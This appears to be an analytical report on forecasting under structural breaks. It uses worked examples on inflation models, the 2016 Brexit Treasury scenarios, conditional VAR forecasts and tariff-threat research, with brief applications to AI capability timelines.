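Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, cite the view of the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry that structural breaks are the main source of forecast failure. Clements and Hendry put most of the blame on location shifts. A simple model shows why. Suppose inflation has a long-run mean of 8 percent and closes half the gap to that mean each quarter:

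forecast for next quarter = 8 + 0.5 × (inflation now − 8)

In the first case, the speed of adjustment changes, so the true coefficient becomes 0.8 while the mean stays at 8. The forecast is then wrong by 0.3 times the gap between inflation and its mean. The forecasts become less accurate, but their errors average about zero because they are positive when inflation is above 8 and negative when it is below.

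Suppose instead that the mean falls to 4. Every forecast is too high by two points, half the shift, and the errors continue until somebody changes the model. The next table shows these errors without random noise. Inflation starts at 8, and each forecast is for one quarter ahead.

| Quarter after the break | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual inflation | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Old model | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
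| Old model with intercept correction | 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| No change from last quarter | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |

The old model also gets the direction wrong. After inflation falls to 6, the model predicts a rise to 7, but inflation falls to 5. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, identifies this as a general weakness of models whose forecasts return towards an estimated equilibrium. When the equilibrium shifts, the forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. Most large economic forecasting models are of this type.

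### Correcting the forecast, and the price of doing so

An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. The old model predicts 7 for the second quarter. Its previous forecast was two points too high, so the corrected forecast is 5, which is right. No correction could have helped in the first quarter, because the forecaster had not yet seen an error.

Differencing subtracts last quarter's equation from this quarter's, which cancels the mean of 8. The resulting rule is that inflation will change next quarter by half as much as it changed this quarter. In the second quarter this gives 6 + 0.5 × (6 − 8), or 5 again. One quarter ahead, the differenced model and the intercept correction always agree in this example. The simplest forecast based on differences is that inflation will not change. This forecast lags behind while inflation is still falling, but it needs no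 estimate of the mean or the speed of adjustment. Petropoulos and colleagues observe that several transformations that protect a model against shifts turn it into a naive rule of this kind, and that such rules are often hard to beat.

These devices have a cost when nothing has broken. Suppose each quarter's inflation also contains noise with a standard deviation of one point. The typical size of the errors (the root mean squared error, in percentage points) is then:

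| | Old model | Corrected or differenced model | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| After a break, once inflation has settled around 4 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.15 |

Without a break, the model's latest error is noise, so adding it to the next forecast doubles the variance of the error and raises the typical error by 41 percent. The no-change forecast raises it by less here only because inflation in the example is fairly persistent. For a series with no persistence, the increase would also be 41 percent.

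The choice therefore depends on the probability of a break, q. The old model's mean squared error is 1 + 4q, compared with 2 for the full correction, so the full correction is better than the old model when q is above 25 percent. At 25 percent, adding only half of the latest error is better than either, with a mean squared error of 1.5. A forecaster can also average several recent errors, which adds less noise but responds more slowly to a break.

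The same trade-off appears in published research. *postshock* (2026), which describes software for forecasting after sudden shocks, summarises a 1996 study by Clements and Hendry that found intercept corrections can reduce bias but may increase the variance of the errors. It also cites Chevillon's finding that the best strategy for longer forecasts depends on the horizon, the sample size and the timing of the shift.

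The next table tests both devices on the Fed's projections from 2020 to 2022, using policymakers' estimate each December of inflation for the year then ending. For example, they had projected 1.8 percent inflation for 2021, but in December 2021 they estimated it at 5.3 percent. The intercept correction adds the 3.5-point difference to their 2.6 percent projection for 2022.

| Year | Fed projection, previous December | With intercept correction | No change | Outcome |
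|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 2022 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 2023 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

In 2022, either the correction or the no-change forecast would have eliminated most of the Fed's error, but in 2023 either would have missed by about three points when the Fed had almost no error. Over the three years, the average miss was 2.4 points for the Fed's projections, 2.7 with the correction and 2.5 for no change. At the end of 2021, a forecaster had one large error and could not tell from it whether inflation had moved to a new level. A year later, the Fed had raised its interest rate from almost zero to more than 4 percent and supply disruptions were easing. These were good reasons not to carry the last error forward, but a forecaster could not have seen them in the inflation figures alone.

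### How much old data to keep

A forecaster can re-estimate the model on recent data instead of correcting the forecast. As Rossi explains, Pesaran and Timmermann showed in 2007 that discarding all the data from before the break is often a mistake, because old data make the estimate less noisy even though they bias it.

Suppose the average shifted four quarters ago, quarterly noise has a standard deviation of one point, and the forecaster estimates the new average by taking the mean of recent quarters. The expected squared error of that estimate is:

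| Data in the window | Shift of half a point | Shift of two points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters since the break | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus 4 earlier quarters | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| The same, plus 20 earlier quarters | 0.22 | 2.82 |

After the small shift, even a window with 20 outdated quarters forecasts better than one with only the four relevant ones. After the large shift, every outdated quarter makes the forecast worse. The forecaster knows neither the size nor the date of the shift. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed a formula for the best window under certain assumptions, and a method that tests different windows on the latest observations. A simpler option is to average the forecasts from every reasonable window. In their simulations such averages did well, especially when the break was small and hard to detect, and Rossi reports that equal weights have also worked well on real data.

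METR's two doubling times for AI time horizons, seven months and 3.6 months, roughly match estimates from a long and a short window of data. Averaging the number of doublings each implies over a year gives growth from a 27-hour time horizon to about 155 hours. This is a reasonable forecast for someone who can't tell whether the faster pace will last.

A forecasting method that uses only recent data can still adapt slowly to a shift. *SynForecast* (2026) tested three methods on artificial monthly series, each 144 months long, in versions with and without a single large shift in level. Each method forecast the last 18 months. NHITS, a neural network that uses only the previous 18 months, was almost unaffected by earlier shifts but did much worse when the shift fell inside its window. AutoETS, which fits a smoothing model to the whole history, lost only a little accuracy from any shift at least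 six months old, and it handled a six-month-old shift far better than the other methods did. A rule that repeats the values from a year earlier lost accuracy only if the shift came within the last year. AutoETS probably did well because smoothing gives recent months more weight, while the network probably did badly because its window mixed data from two levels.

The window also affects how uncertain a forecast appears. Rossi notes that the Fed bases the uncertainty around its projections on forecast errors from the previous 20 years. The 20 years before December 2020 included nothing like the inflation of the 1970s, so the stated uncertainty was a poor guide to the risk of a large rise.

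### Allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

Correcting errors and choosing windows both deal with past breaks, but a five-year forecast also has to allow for new ones. Pesaran and colleagues point out that the Bai and Perron method can't do this, because it treats the regimes as unrelated and doesn't model any that begin after the sample ends. Their own method allows for new breaks by drawing the coefficients of every regime, past or future, from a common distribution.

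They applied it to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, using data from July 1947 to December 1997 to forecast each of the following 60 months. The data supported six breaks, and so seven regimes, each with its own average, persistence and volatility. At that rate of about 0.12 breaks a year, a forecast that assumes no new break over five years ignores a roughly 45 percent chance of at least one.

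The method forecasts each possible case separately and weights the results by the cases' probabilities, as in the identity for unconditional forecasts at the beginning of this report. If no break occurs, the coefficients of the last regime continue to apply. If one occurs in, say, the tenth month, the simulation continues with coefficients drawn at random from the common distribution. The probability of that case is the chance that the regime survives until then, multiplied by the chance that it ends at that point. Other cases contain two or more breaks. The chance of a break grows with the horizon, so short-range forecasts rely mostly on the last regime and longer-range ones increasingly on the common distribution.

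The method's typical error over the 60 months was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole sample, 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years and 2.04 for one that gradually discounted older data. Its advantage was greatest after 2000, when interest rates fell sharply. In 2001 and 2002, two thirds of the outcomes fell in the extreme tails of the forecast that assumed no new break, while none fell in the tails of the forecast that allowed for one. These figures come from the 2004 working paper. The published version, *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006), also reports that the method forecast better than a range of alternatives.

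However, all 60 forecasts started from the same month, so they test the method on only one path of interest rates. Rates happened to fall over that period, which may also have helped the method. The coefficients at the centre of the common distribution imply a long-run interest rate of about 3.4 percent, while the actual rate at the end of 1997 was above 5 percent, so allowing for a new regime pulled the forecasts down. If rates had risen, this would have made the central forecast worse, though the wider range of outcomes would still have been useful.

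### How common breaks are, and what has helped

Breaks are common in economic data, but methods designed for them have improved forecasts less than one might expect. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994 working paper, published in 1996), Stock and Watson tested 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993. They searched for a single break and found instability in half of the series, including every series for inflation and interest rates. They also examined all 5,700 ways of using one series to help predict another and found roughly 60 to 70 percent of these relationships unstable, depending on the test.

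Stock and Watson then compared 16 forecasting models on the years from 1979 on, to include the turbulence of the Volcker period. Some models kept their original coefficients, some used rolling windows, and some let the coefficients drift continually. In 57 percent of the pairs, the most accurate model either had fixed coefficients or re-estimated them each month on all the data so far. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients were the most accurate in only 10 percent. Models with fixed coefficients occasionally failed badly, so re-estimating on all past data was safer. In 99 percent of the pairs, the two-variable model re-estimated this way had a mean squared error at most 8.7 percent above that of the best model. The more adaptive models were no better at avoiding extreme failures.

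The paper also contains evidence against the emphasis that Clements and Hendry place on location shifts. Tests for errors accumulating in one direction rarely found any, which suggested to Stock and Watson that shifts in the intercept were not a major feature of their data. But they measured some series, including interest rates, as monthly changes, where a lasting shift in level appears as a single unusual month. They also forecast only one month ahead, and a location shift causes much larger errors at longer horizons. If a series closes 5 percent of the gap to its mean each month, using an outdated mean causes an error of 5 percent of the shift one month ahead, but 71 percent two years ahead. AI forecasts are usually made years ahead, so a wrong long-run growth rate matters much more for them than it did in this test.

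Rossi shows that a model's coefficients can change without making its forecasts worse, for instance if the noise shrinks at the same time, and that forecasts can get worse while the coefficients stay constant. A forecaster should therefore track recent accuracy directly and not rely on tests for structural breaks.

Even so, choosing whichever model has been accurate lately is risky. Stock's example is the use of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates to predict GDP growth a year ahead. From 1971 to 1984, adding the gap to a simple model cut the mean squared error by 52 percent. From 1985 to 1999, adding it made the error two and a half times as large. Simple rules, such as using the model that did best over the past two years, also performed poorly in comparisons, because they often picked a model that had been accurate by chance.

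The remedies with the best record combine many forecasts. Rossi's review reports strong results for combinations of models, often with equal weights, and for surveys of professional forecasters, which average many people's methods. Stock explains that combining works because different predictors in US data have tended to fail at different times, so their failures partly cancel out. When AI policy changes, predictors may instead fail at the same time, because a binding limit on training would slow most measures of AI capability together.

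## The 2016 Brexit forecasts and conditioning on a policy choice

On 23 June 2016 the United Kingdom voted on whether to leave the European Union. Unlike with most structural breaks, forecasters knew the date in advance, and many published estimates of what a vote to leave would do. The best known was *The Immediate Economic Impact of Leaving the EU* (HM Treasury, 2016), which the finance ministry released a month before the vote, while its head, George Osborne, was campaigning to stay. Its forecast for the following two years was conditional on a vote to leave, and it gave no probability of that result.

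### The Treasury's two scenarios

The Treasury started from the official forecast of March 2016, which assumed the UK would stay in the EU, and subtracted three effects. Companies and households would spend less because they expected to be poorer outside the EU. They would also postpone spending until they knew the new rules. Investors would demand higher returns on British assets, which would make borrowing more expensive. The Treasury combined these effects using a large model of the world economy.

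The Treasury had to use the most judgement in estimating the effect of uncertainty. It averaged six measures, including consumer surveys and the expected volatility of share prices, into a single index, and used more than 25 years of data to estimate how the economy behaves after the index rises. Its main "shock" scenario assumed that a vote to leave would raise the index by one standard deviation and keep it there for two years. It also assumed that the UK would eventually negotiate a trade agreement with the EU. In the "severe shock" scenario, the index rose by 1.5 standard deviations and the UK left without such an agreement.

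| | Stay in the EU | Shock | Severe shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over two years | 4.4% | 0.4% | −2.0% |
| Quarters of falling output | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| GDP after two years, compared with staying | – | −3.6% | −6.0% |
| Unemployment, compared with staying | – | +520,000 | +820,000 |
| Sterling, compared with staying | – | −12% | −15% |

The growth figures compound the Treasury's rounded quarterly rates, so they do not exactly match the GDP gaps. In the shock scenario's recession, output fell by 0.1 percent in each of four quarters. Lilico pointed out in *The Spectator* that if output had instead alternated between falling by 0.2 percent and not changing, the loss would have been the same but without a recession.

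The Treasury said it was analysing scenarios, not trying to forecast the many policy decisions that would follow the vote. But Osborne wrote in the foreword, without qualification, that leaving would cause a recession. The Treasury called the severe scenario a "credible risk" without putting a number on that risk, and it included no scenario milder than the main one. An earlier Treasury paper on the long-run effects had included a milder option, in which the UK stayed in the EU's single market, and Lilico criticised the Treasury for dropping it.

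### The outcome by mid-2018

The recession did not happen. In the official figures published at the time, output grew in all eight quarters, by a little over 3 percent in total. Unemployment fell from 4.9 to 4.0 percent, the lowest rate since the 1970s. The Treasury had expected share prices to fall by about 20 percent immediately, but the FTSE 100 index was above its pre-vote level within a week, partly because a weaker pound raises the value of its companies' foreign earnings. The pound did fall by roughly the predicted amount, on top of an earlier decline that the Bank of England attributed partly to the risk of a vote to leave.

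Growth was nearly three percentage points higher than in the shock scenario, but only part of that error was about the effect of the vote. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Born and colleagues that the vote had cost the UK 1.7 to 2.5 percent of output by 2018. Adding about 2 percent to actual growth suggests that the economy would have grown by a little over 5 percent if voters had chosen to stay, compared with 4.4 percent in the official forecast. So roughly one point of the error came from a baseline that was too pessimistic, and nearly two came from overestimating the effect of the vote. The split is approximate because growth after a vote to stay can only be estimated.

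### Why the effect was smaller than forecast

Some of the Treasury's assumptions were wrong. Its forecast covered the two years after the vote, which it treated as the time available for negotiating withdrawal. The government did not give formal notice under Article 50, the EU's exit procedure, until March 2017, and the UK stayed in the single market until the end of 2020. Exporters therefore traded under the old rules with a cheaper currency for four and a half years. Bloom and colleagues cite research by Freeman and colleagues, who found that the new trading arrangements caused a sharp fall in goods trade with the EU only when they took effect in 2021.

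The Treasury also assumed the Bank of England would leave its interest rate unchanged. It could not tell whether the Bank would cut the rate to support spending or raise it to contain inflation. In August 2016 the Bank cut the rate from 0.5 to 0.25 percent and resumed buying bonds.

These two assumptions cannot account for the whole error. When the Bank published its own forecast that August, it knew the result of the vote and the size of its stimulus, and it knew that the government had not yet begun the exit procedure. It still predicted growth of only 0.8 percent in 2017, and actual growth was about 1.8 percent. The Bank, too, had expected the vote to do more harm than it did, or to do it sooner.

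The estimated effect of uncertainty may have been one cause. According to the Treasury, the index had been above the level in the shock scenario only 7 percent of the time since 1989, or about two years in total. The highest readings came during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. With so few observations, it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of failing banks. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead up to the referendum* (2017) noted that leaving the EU had no precedent and that any estimate would be highly uncertain.

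### The cost over a decade

The longer-run forecasts look much better. Estimating the cost of Brexit requires an estimate of how the UK economy would have grown without it. One way to get this is the synthetic control method, in which economists take a weighted average of other countries, choosing the weights so that the average closely matches the UK before 2016. They then keep the weights fixed and compare the UK with the average afterwards. Bloom and colleagues list three such studies. Born and colleagues found a loss of 1.7 to 2.5 percent by 2018, Springford found 5.5 percent by mid-2022, and Alabrese and colleagues found 5 to 10 percent by 2022.

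The estimated loss from Brexit depends on the weights given to the comparison countries. In Bloom and colleagues' own synthetic control, the United States has a weight of 61 percent, so strong American growth raises the estimate even when its causes are unrelated to Brexit. They therefore tried four simpler ways of weighting up to 33 countries. By early 2025, UK output per head was 6 to 10 percent lower than in the comparison groups, and 8 percent lower on average. The smallest gap came from giving large, nearby economies the most weight.

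They also compared British firms with each other, using a survey that asked roughly 7,000 firms how much they had depended on the EU before the referendum, for example for sales, supplies and workers. They tested whether growth slowed more after 2016 at the more dependent firms. At a firm with average dependence, employment grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly than it otherwise would have. Combining the effects on employment, investment and productivity gave a loss of 6 percent of GDP. This method assumes Brexit did not affect firms without EU links, so it misses any general fall in demand.

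Before the referendum, the average forecast of the long-run loss was about 4 percent. Bloom and colleagues put the actual loss at 4 to 6 percent by 2021 and 6 to 8 percent by 2025. They suggest the forecasts were too low over the decade partly because few people expected the exit process to take so long. In its long-run paper, the Treasury had predicted a loss of 6.2 percent after 15 years under a negotiated trade agreement, the kind of arrangement the UK eventually chose. On these estimates, the Treasury was roughly right about the long run but expected far too much of the damage to come in the first two years.

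The size of the long-run loss is still disputed, but the direction of the effect is much better established. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, accepts that Brexit probably had some negative effects but considers the estimate of up to 8 percent almost entirely wrong. China Daily (2025) reports that the UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, puts the damage at 4 percent. A later version of Bloom and colleagues' paper keeps the range for GDP but lowers the top estimate for lost investment from 18 to 13 percent.

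### Computing a conditional forecast

Many conditional forecasts use a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predict each variable from the recent values of all the variables. *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Waggoner and Zha, 1998) shows how to calculate the full range of outcomes when the forecaster fixes the future path of one variable.

Consider a forecast one year ahead for growth and the central bank's interest rate. Two independent shocks, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, can move the economy away from its expected path. A positive demand shock, D, raises growth and leads the central bank to raise its rate. A positive policy shock, P, is a rise in the rate that demand does not explain, and it reduces growth:

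growth = 2 + D − 0.5P

interest rate = 3 + 0.8D + 0.6P

The unconditional forecast is 2 percent growth and a 3 percent interest rate. To forecast growth if the rate is 2 percent, the shocks must satisfy 0.8D + 0.6P = −1. The most likely pair is the one with the smallest D² + P², which is D = −0.8 and P = −0.6. Growth is then 2 − 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.5 percent. The forecast falls even though the rate is lower, because central banks usually cut rates when demand is weak.

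The economist can make this calculation without a theory of cause and effect. In the example, surprises in growth and in the interest rate have a covariance of 0.5, and surprises in the rate have a variance of one. Both can be estimated from past data. A rate one point lower than expected therefore lowers the growth forecast by half a point. Waggoner and Zha prove that the forecast is the same however the economist divides the surprises into underlying shocks.

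For a minister or central banker who is deciding whether to cut the rate, 1.5 percent is the wrong number. Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018), in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, therefore require the forecaster to say which shock brings the condition about. The other shocks keep their usual distributions. The same interest rate then leads to very different forecasts:

| Cause of the 2% interest rate | Average D | Average P | Growth forecast |
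|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely combination | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.5% |
| Policy shock only | 0 | −1.67 | 2.8% |
| Demand shock only | −1.25 | 0 | 0.75% |

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues found the same reversal in a model of the US economy when they lowered the interest rate to 1 percent for two years. Output growth and inflation were lower than in the unconditional forecast when they conditioned on the rate alone, but higher when policy shocks caused the cut. The second result is only as reliable as the assumptions used to separate policy shocks from other shocks. Conditioning on the rate alone does not require those assumptions.

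The policy scenario is also more uncertain. In the example, growth has a standard deviation of 1.67 points if policy alone must keep the rate at 2 percent, compared with 1.0 for the most likely combination of shocks. When demand is strong, policy has to become even looser to stop the rate from rising, which increases growth further. The scenario is less plausible too, because it requires a policy shock of 1.67 standard deviations. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues measure how far a scenario's shocks are from their usual distribution and express the result as the bias of a coin. A scenario equivalent to a coin that lands heads 50.1 percent of the time is realistic, while one equivalent to 99 percent is very unlikely.

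Real forecasts must also allow for errors in the estimated equations. Waggoner and Zha tested this with a forecast from December 1980, giving their model the actual interest rates for the next four years. With the coefficients fixed at their best estimates, the model missed most of what followed, including the fall in inflation. When they allowed for uncertainty about the coefficients, most outcomes fell inside or close to the 68 percent bands. Their method can also condition on a range, such as an interest rate within two percentage points of a given path. The forecaster simulates many futures and keeps those in which the rate stays within that range.

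### The Lucas critique and modest interventions

Even a forecaster who knows why a policy changed may be using a model that no longer applies. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people base their decisions on the policies they expect, so a new policy can change the relationships that economists estimated under the old one. Suppose interest-rate cuts have usually lasted six months and companies have borrowed little extra in response. A model fitted to those cuts would predict little extra borrowing after a cut that everyone expected to last ten years, and it would probably be wrong.

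The economist Eric Leeper recalled in an interview with the Richmond Fed that this argument led some economists to conclude that VARs were useless for analysing policy. Others, he said, built models of individual decisions and became confident that they could fine-tune the economy with them. Leeper and Zha's *Modest policy interventions* (2003) proposes a test for when it is safe to keep using the old model.

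An intervention's direct effect is what the old model predicts if people's beliefs about the policy regime stay the same. The rest of its effect comes from people changing those beliefs. One test of whether an intervention is unusual enough that people may conclude the regime has changed is to divide the direct effect by its usual standard deviation and see whether the result is close to two or higher. If every policy surprise has the same lasting effect, n surprises of a standard deviations each, all in the same direction, score a × √n. For example, a single surprise of one standard deviation scores 1, and four in a row score 2.

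Leeper and Zha tried this in a simulated economy where the central bank switches between slow and fast money growth and the public has to infer which regime is in force. The table shows the effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect.

| Monthly policy surprise, in standard deviations | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
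| 0.33 for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 for four months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.67 for 48 months, if fast-growth regimes are brief | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| 0.67 for 48 months, if the regimes are similar | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The small surprises that last for 48 months and the huge ones that last for four months add up to the same total. The small ones gradually convince the public that the regime has changed, which cancels the whole boost to output that the old model predicts. The huge ones change beliefs almost at once, but the old beliefs return when the surprises stop. A high score means only that the old model may be inaccurate. As the last row shows, when the two regimes are similar, the model remains accurate even after an intervention that fails the test.

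Leaving the EU was not a modest intervention, since it permanently replaced the rules under which British companies traded. For AI, the simulations suggest that a sudden halt to chip exports may leave past trends almost intact if it ends within a month, while a mild restriction that companies come to regard as permanent could change where they build data centres and which chips they design.

### Scenarios and their probabilities

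After the Bank of England failed to foresee the inflation of 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), recommended that the Bank publish selected alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast and put less emphasis on the central forecast. It also recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as shaded bands. Bernanke thought scenarios would help the public understand the risks and how the Bank might respond to them.

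The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of the review's recommendations. By November 2024, its policymakers were describing three cases for how quickly inflationary pressure might fade. In May 2025 the Bank published one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation, but did not give either a numerical probability.

Scenarios may improve communication without making forecasts more accurate. Continuum Economics' *BoE Forecast Report* notes that the central banks of the United States and Sweden already used alternative scenarios but made errors similar to the Bank of England's. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts, despite their large recent errors, were accurate compared with common benchmarks.

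The main argument for attaching probabilities is that readers otherwise have to guess them. The Treasury's "credible risk" could mean 5 percent to one reader and 40 percent to another, and nobody can score such a phrase afterwards. Probabilities also allow a reader to turn conditional forecasts into an unconditional one. In the months before the referendum, betting odds implied about a 30 percent chance of a vote to leave. Combining this with the Treasury's shock scenario and the official forecast for staying gives expected growth over two years of:

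0.7 × 4.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 3.2 percent

This forecast is very close to what happened, but only by luck. The UK voted to leave, and the forecast for that case, 0.4 percent, was too low. The forecast for staying was probably too low as well. An accurate unconditional forecast can hide serious errors in the conditional forecasts it combines, so forecasters should also score each conditional forecast whose condition comes true. The same applies to AI timelines that assume no deliberate slowdown.

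There are also good reasons to leave probabilities out. To test whether it could survive a deep recession, a bank needs a detailed scenario, however unlikely. Any exact path for the economy has practically no chance of occurring, so a probability makes sense only for a range of similar paths. And an institution that sets policy cannot easily publish the chances of its own future decisions, because people would read them as a signal of its intentions. Guidance about future policy may have side effects even without probabilities. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses introduced by Aikman and Barwell, the economist Tomasz Wieladek warned that basing interest-rate guidance on scenarios could raise the extra return that investors demand for holding British assets.

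Outside forecasters do not control the policy, so they are freer to give probabilities. They can define each scenario as a range, such as the government giving notice of exit within three months of the vote, and estimate its probability separately from its effects. If the Treasury's analysis had treated the timing of exit and the Bank's response this way, readers could have seen how much its forecast depended on each.

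## Tariff threats, from China's WTO entry to 2025

From 1980 to 2001, the United States taxed Chinese goods at the same low rates as goods from most other countries, but the arrangement came up for renewal every year. If the US had let it lapse in 2000, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have jumped from 4 to 31 percent, under rates that Congress set in 1930. In the 1990s, after the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress voted every year on whether to end the arrangement. The House passed a bill to end it three times, but none became law. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, and the US made the low rates permanent the next month.

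Tariffs barely changed, but Chinese exports to the US boomed. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) attributes more than a third of the export growth between 2000 and 2005 to the end of the tariff threat. In regime-switching terms, the US stayed in the low-tariff regime throughout, but the chance of leaving it fell.

### Why a firm waits

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer can spend 100 on a production line for American customers. If tariffs stay low, the line would earn 6 in the first year and 120 over all later years. After the first year, the firm learns whether the US has permanently raised tariffs, which would cut later profits to 60. The firm can invest now or wait until it knows. All amounts are in today's money.

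| | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 26 | 20 |
| 20% chance of high tariffs | 14 | 16 |
| The same threat, but later profits of 200 if tariffs stay low | 78 | 80 |
| The same threat, but the firm can resell the line for 100 | 22 | 16 |

In the second row, investing now is worth 6 + 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 60 − 100, or 14. Waiting is worth 0.8 × (120 − 100), or 16, because the firm keeps its money if tariffs rise. The firm therefore waits, even though investing now would make money on average. Waiting gives up 6 in first-year profit but avoids a 20 percent chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 8. The firm would invest at once if the chance of high tariffs were below 15 percent.

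The third row shows that improving the good outcome does not make the firm invest sooner, since a firm that waits can still benefit from it. Only the bad outcome affects the timing. In the last row, the firm can recover its money, so it has no reason to wait.

Handley and Limão extend this logic to many years. In their model, exporters face an annual hazard that the US will switch to the high tariffs, and a firm has an 85 percent chance of surviving each year as an exporter. Compared with a world of permanently low tariffs, the current profit that a firm needs before it will enter the market is higher by the factor

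(1 + u) / (1 + uω), where u = hazard × 0.85 / 0.15

Here ω is profit under high tariffs as a share of profit under low ones. Handley and Limão estimate the hazard at 0.13 a year, which makes u about 0.73. High tariffs would have cut profits by 52 percent in the average industry, so ω is 0.48 and the factor is 1.28. The threat alone therefore meant that a firm needed 28 percent higher current profits to enter.

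### Measuring a threat that never came true

Exporters' fears do not appear in official statistics, so Handley and Limão inferred them by comparing 3,211 product categories. A return to the 1930 tariff rates would have hurt some categories much more than others. If the threat had held exports back, exports of the most threatened products should have grown fastest once it ended. Between 2000 and 2005, exports grew about 21 percent more in the more threatened two thirds of categories than in the rest.

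Several checks support a causal reading. Exports of the threatened products did not grow unusually fast from China to the European Union or Japan, or from Taiwan to the United States. Taiwan joined the WTO at almost the same time as China but had never faced an annual vote. The effect first became statistically significant in 2002, and it appeared only in industries where exporters had large costs they could not recover, which is consistent with the prediction in the last row of the table.

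The full model implies that ending the threat raised China's exports to the US by 38 percent. Without that change, Chinese goods would have made up 3.3 percent of American spending on manufactures in 2005, rather than 4.5 percent. The threat had been as costly to American consumers as a permanent tariff increase of 13 percentage points.

The hazard of 0.13 describes what exporters believed about an event that never happened, so nobody can check it directly. If it was right, there was a 25 percent chance of a decade without a tariff increase, so the absence of an increase does not rule out that figure.

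*Trade-Policy Dynamics* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2021) explains the same boom differently. The products with the most to lose after 2000 were also those whose tariffs had fallen most in 1980, and trade can take 20 years to complete 90 percent of its response to a tariff cut. Growth after 2001 may therefore have been a delayed response to earlier events. In the paper's model, the annual chance of losing the low rates peaked at 81 percent in 1981 and fell to 5 to 10 percent by the late 1990s. It fell by less than two percentage points between 1999 and 2008, so joining the WTO made little difference in the model.

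Handley and Limão's finding that exports of the threatened products grew no faster than others between 1996 and 1999 counts against this view, because a slow adjustment should also have been visible in those years. Both teams agree that fear of higher tariffs held exports back, but they disagree about when that fear ended.

### Tariffs that firms expected to end

In 2018 the US raised tariffs on China, under a new schedule rather than the 1930 one. The median rate rose from about 3 percent in January 2018 to about 25 percent in August 2019. *Trade war and peace* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly customs data, grouped into years, to infer what firms had expected. Before the increase, imports of the goods that later faced the highest new tariffs did not fall relative to imports of other goods. Firms apparently did not expect the trade war, even though Donald Trump had campaigned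 on higher tariffs in 2016.

Once the tariffs were in force, imports dropped, levelled off for a while and then fell further, although the tariffs stayed about the same. In the model, this pattern results from changing beliefs about whether the trade war would end. The perceived annual chance of it ending is estimated at 75 percent in 2019, 72 percent in 2020, 35 percent in 2021 and 21 percent in 2023. Its expected duration therefore rose from 1.4 years at the end of Trump's first term to 4.8 years under Joe Biden.

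These beliefs have large effects on imports. If the tariffs stayed forever but firms always believed they had a 21 percent chance of ending each year, imports from China would eventually settle 39 percent below their level before the trade war. If firms believed from the start that the same tariffs were permanent, imports would settle 53 percent below that level. *Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities from Incredible Trade Reforms* finds that the long-run response of trade to a permanent tariff change is more than four times the short-run response, and that it takes about five years to close half the gap between them.

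The current tariff can therefore be a poor guide to what firms will do. The next table gives the average tariff a firm should expect over ten years, using rates and probabilities close to those above. For simplicity, each change is assumed to be permanent.

| Tariff today | Chance of a change each year | Expected ten-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% chance of a rise to 31% | 15% |
| 25% | 72% chance of a return to 4% | 7% |
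| 25% | 21% chance of a return to 4% | 13% |

A firm planning a factory should worry more about the first row than the second, even though the tariff in the second row is six times as high.

The 2025 paper estimates that before the trade war, firms still saw a 13.6 percent annual chance of a return to the 1930 rates. That is almost the same as Handley and Limão's figure for the period before China joined the WTO, when the low rates were only temporary. However, the estimate assumes that the trade war reduced this chance to zero. The threat had not disappeared by February 2026, when the US International Trade Commission announced a study of what revoking China's permanent status would cost (Caixin Global, *US Weighs Cost of Stripping China's Permanent Normal Trade Status*, 2026).

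### April 2025 and the reference forecast

On 2 April 2025 Trump, now in his second term, announced tariffs on imports from almost every country. A week later he paused the higher country-specific rates, leaving most countries at 10 percent, but raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 145 percent. In May the US and China agreed to suspend most of their increases, and deals with other governments followed.

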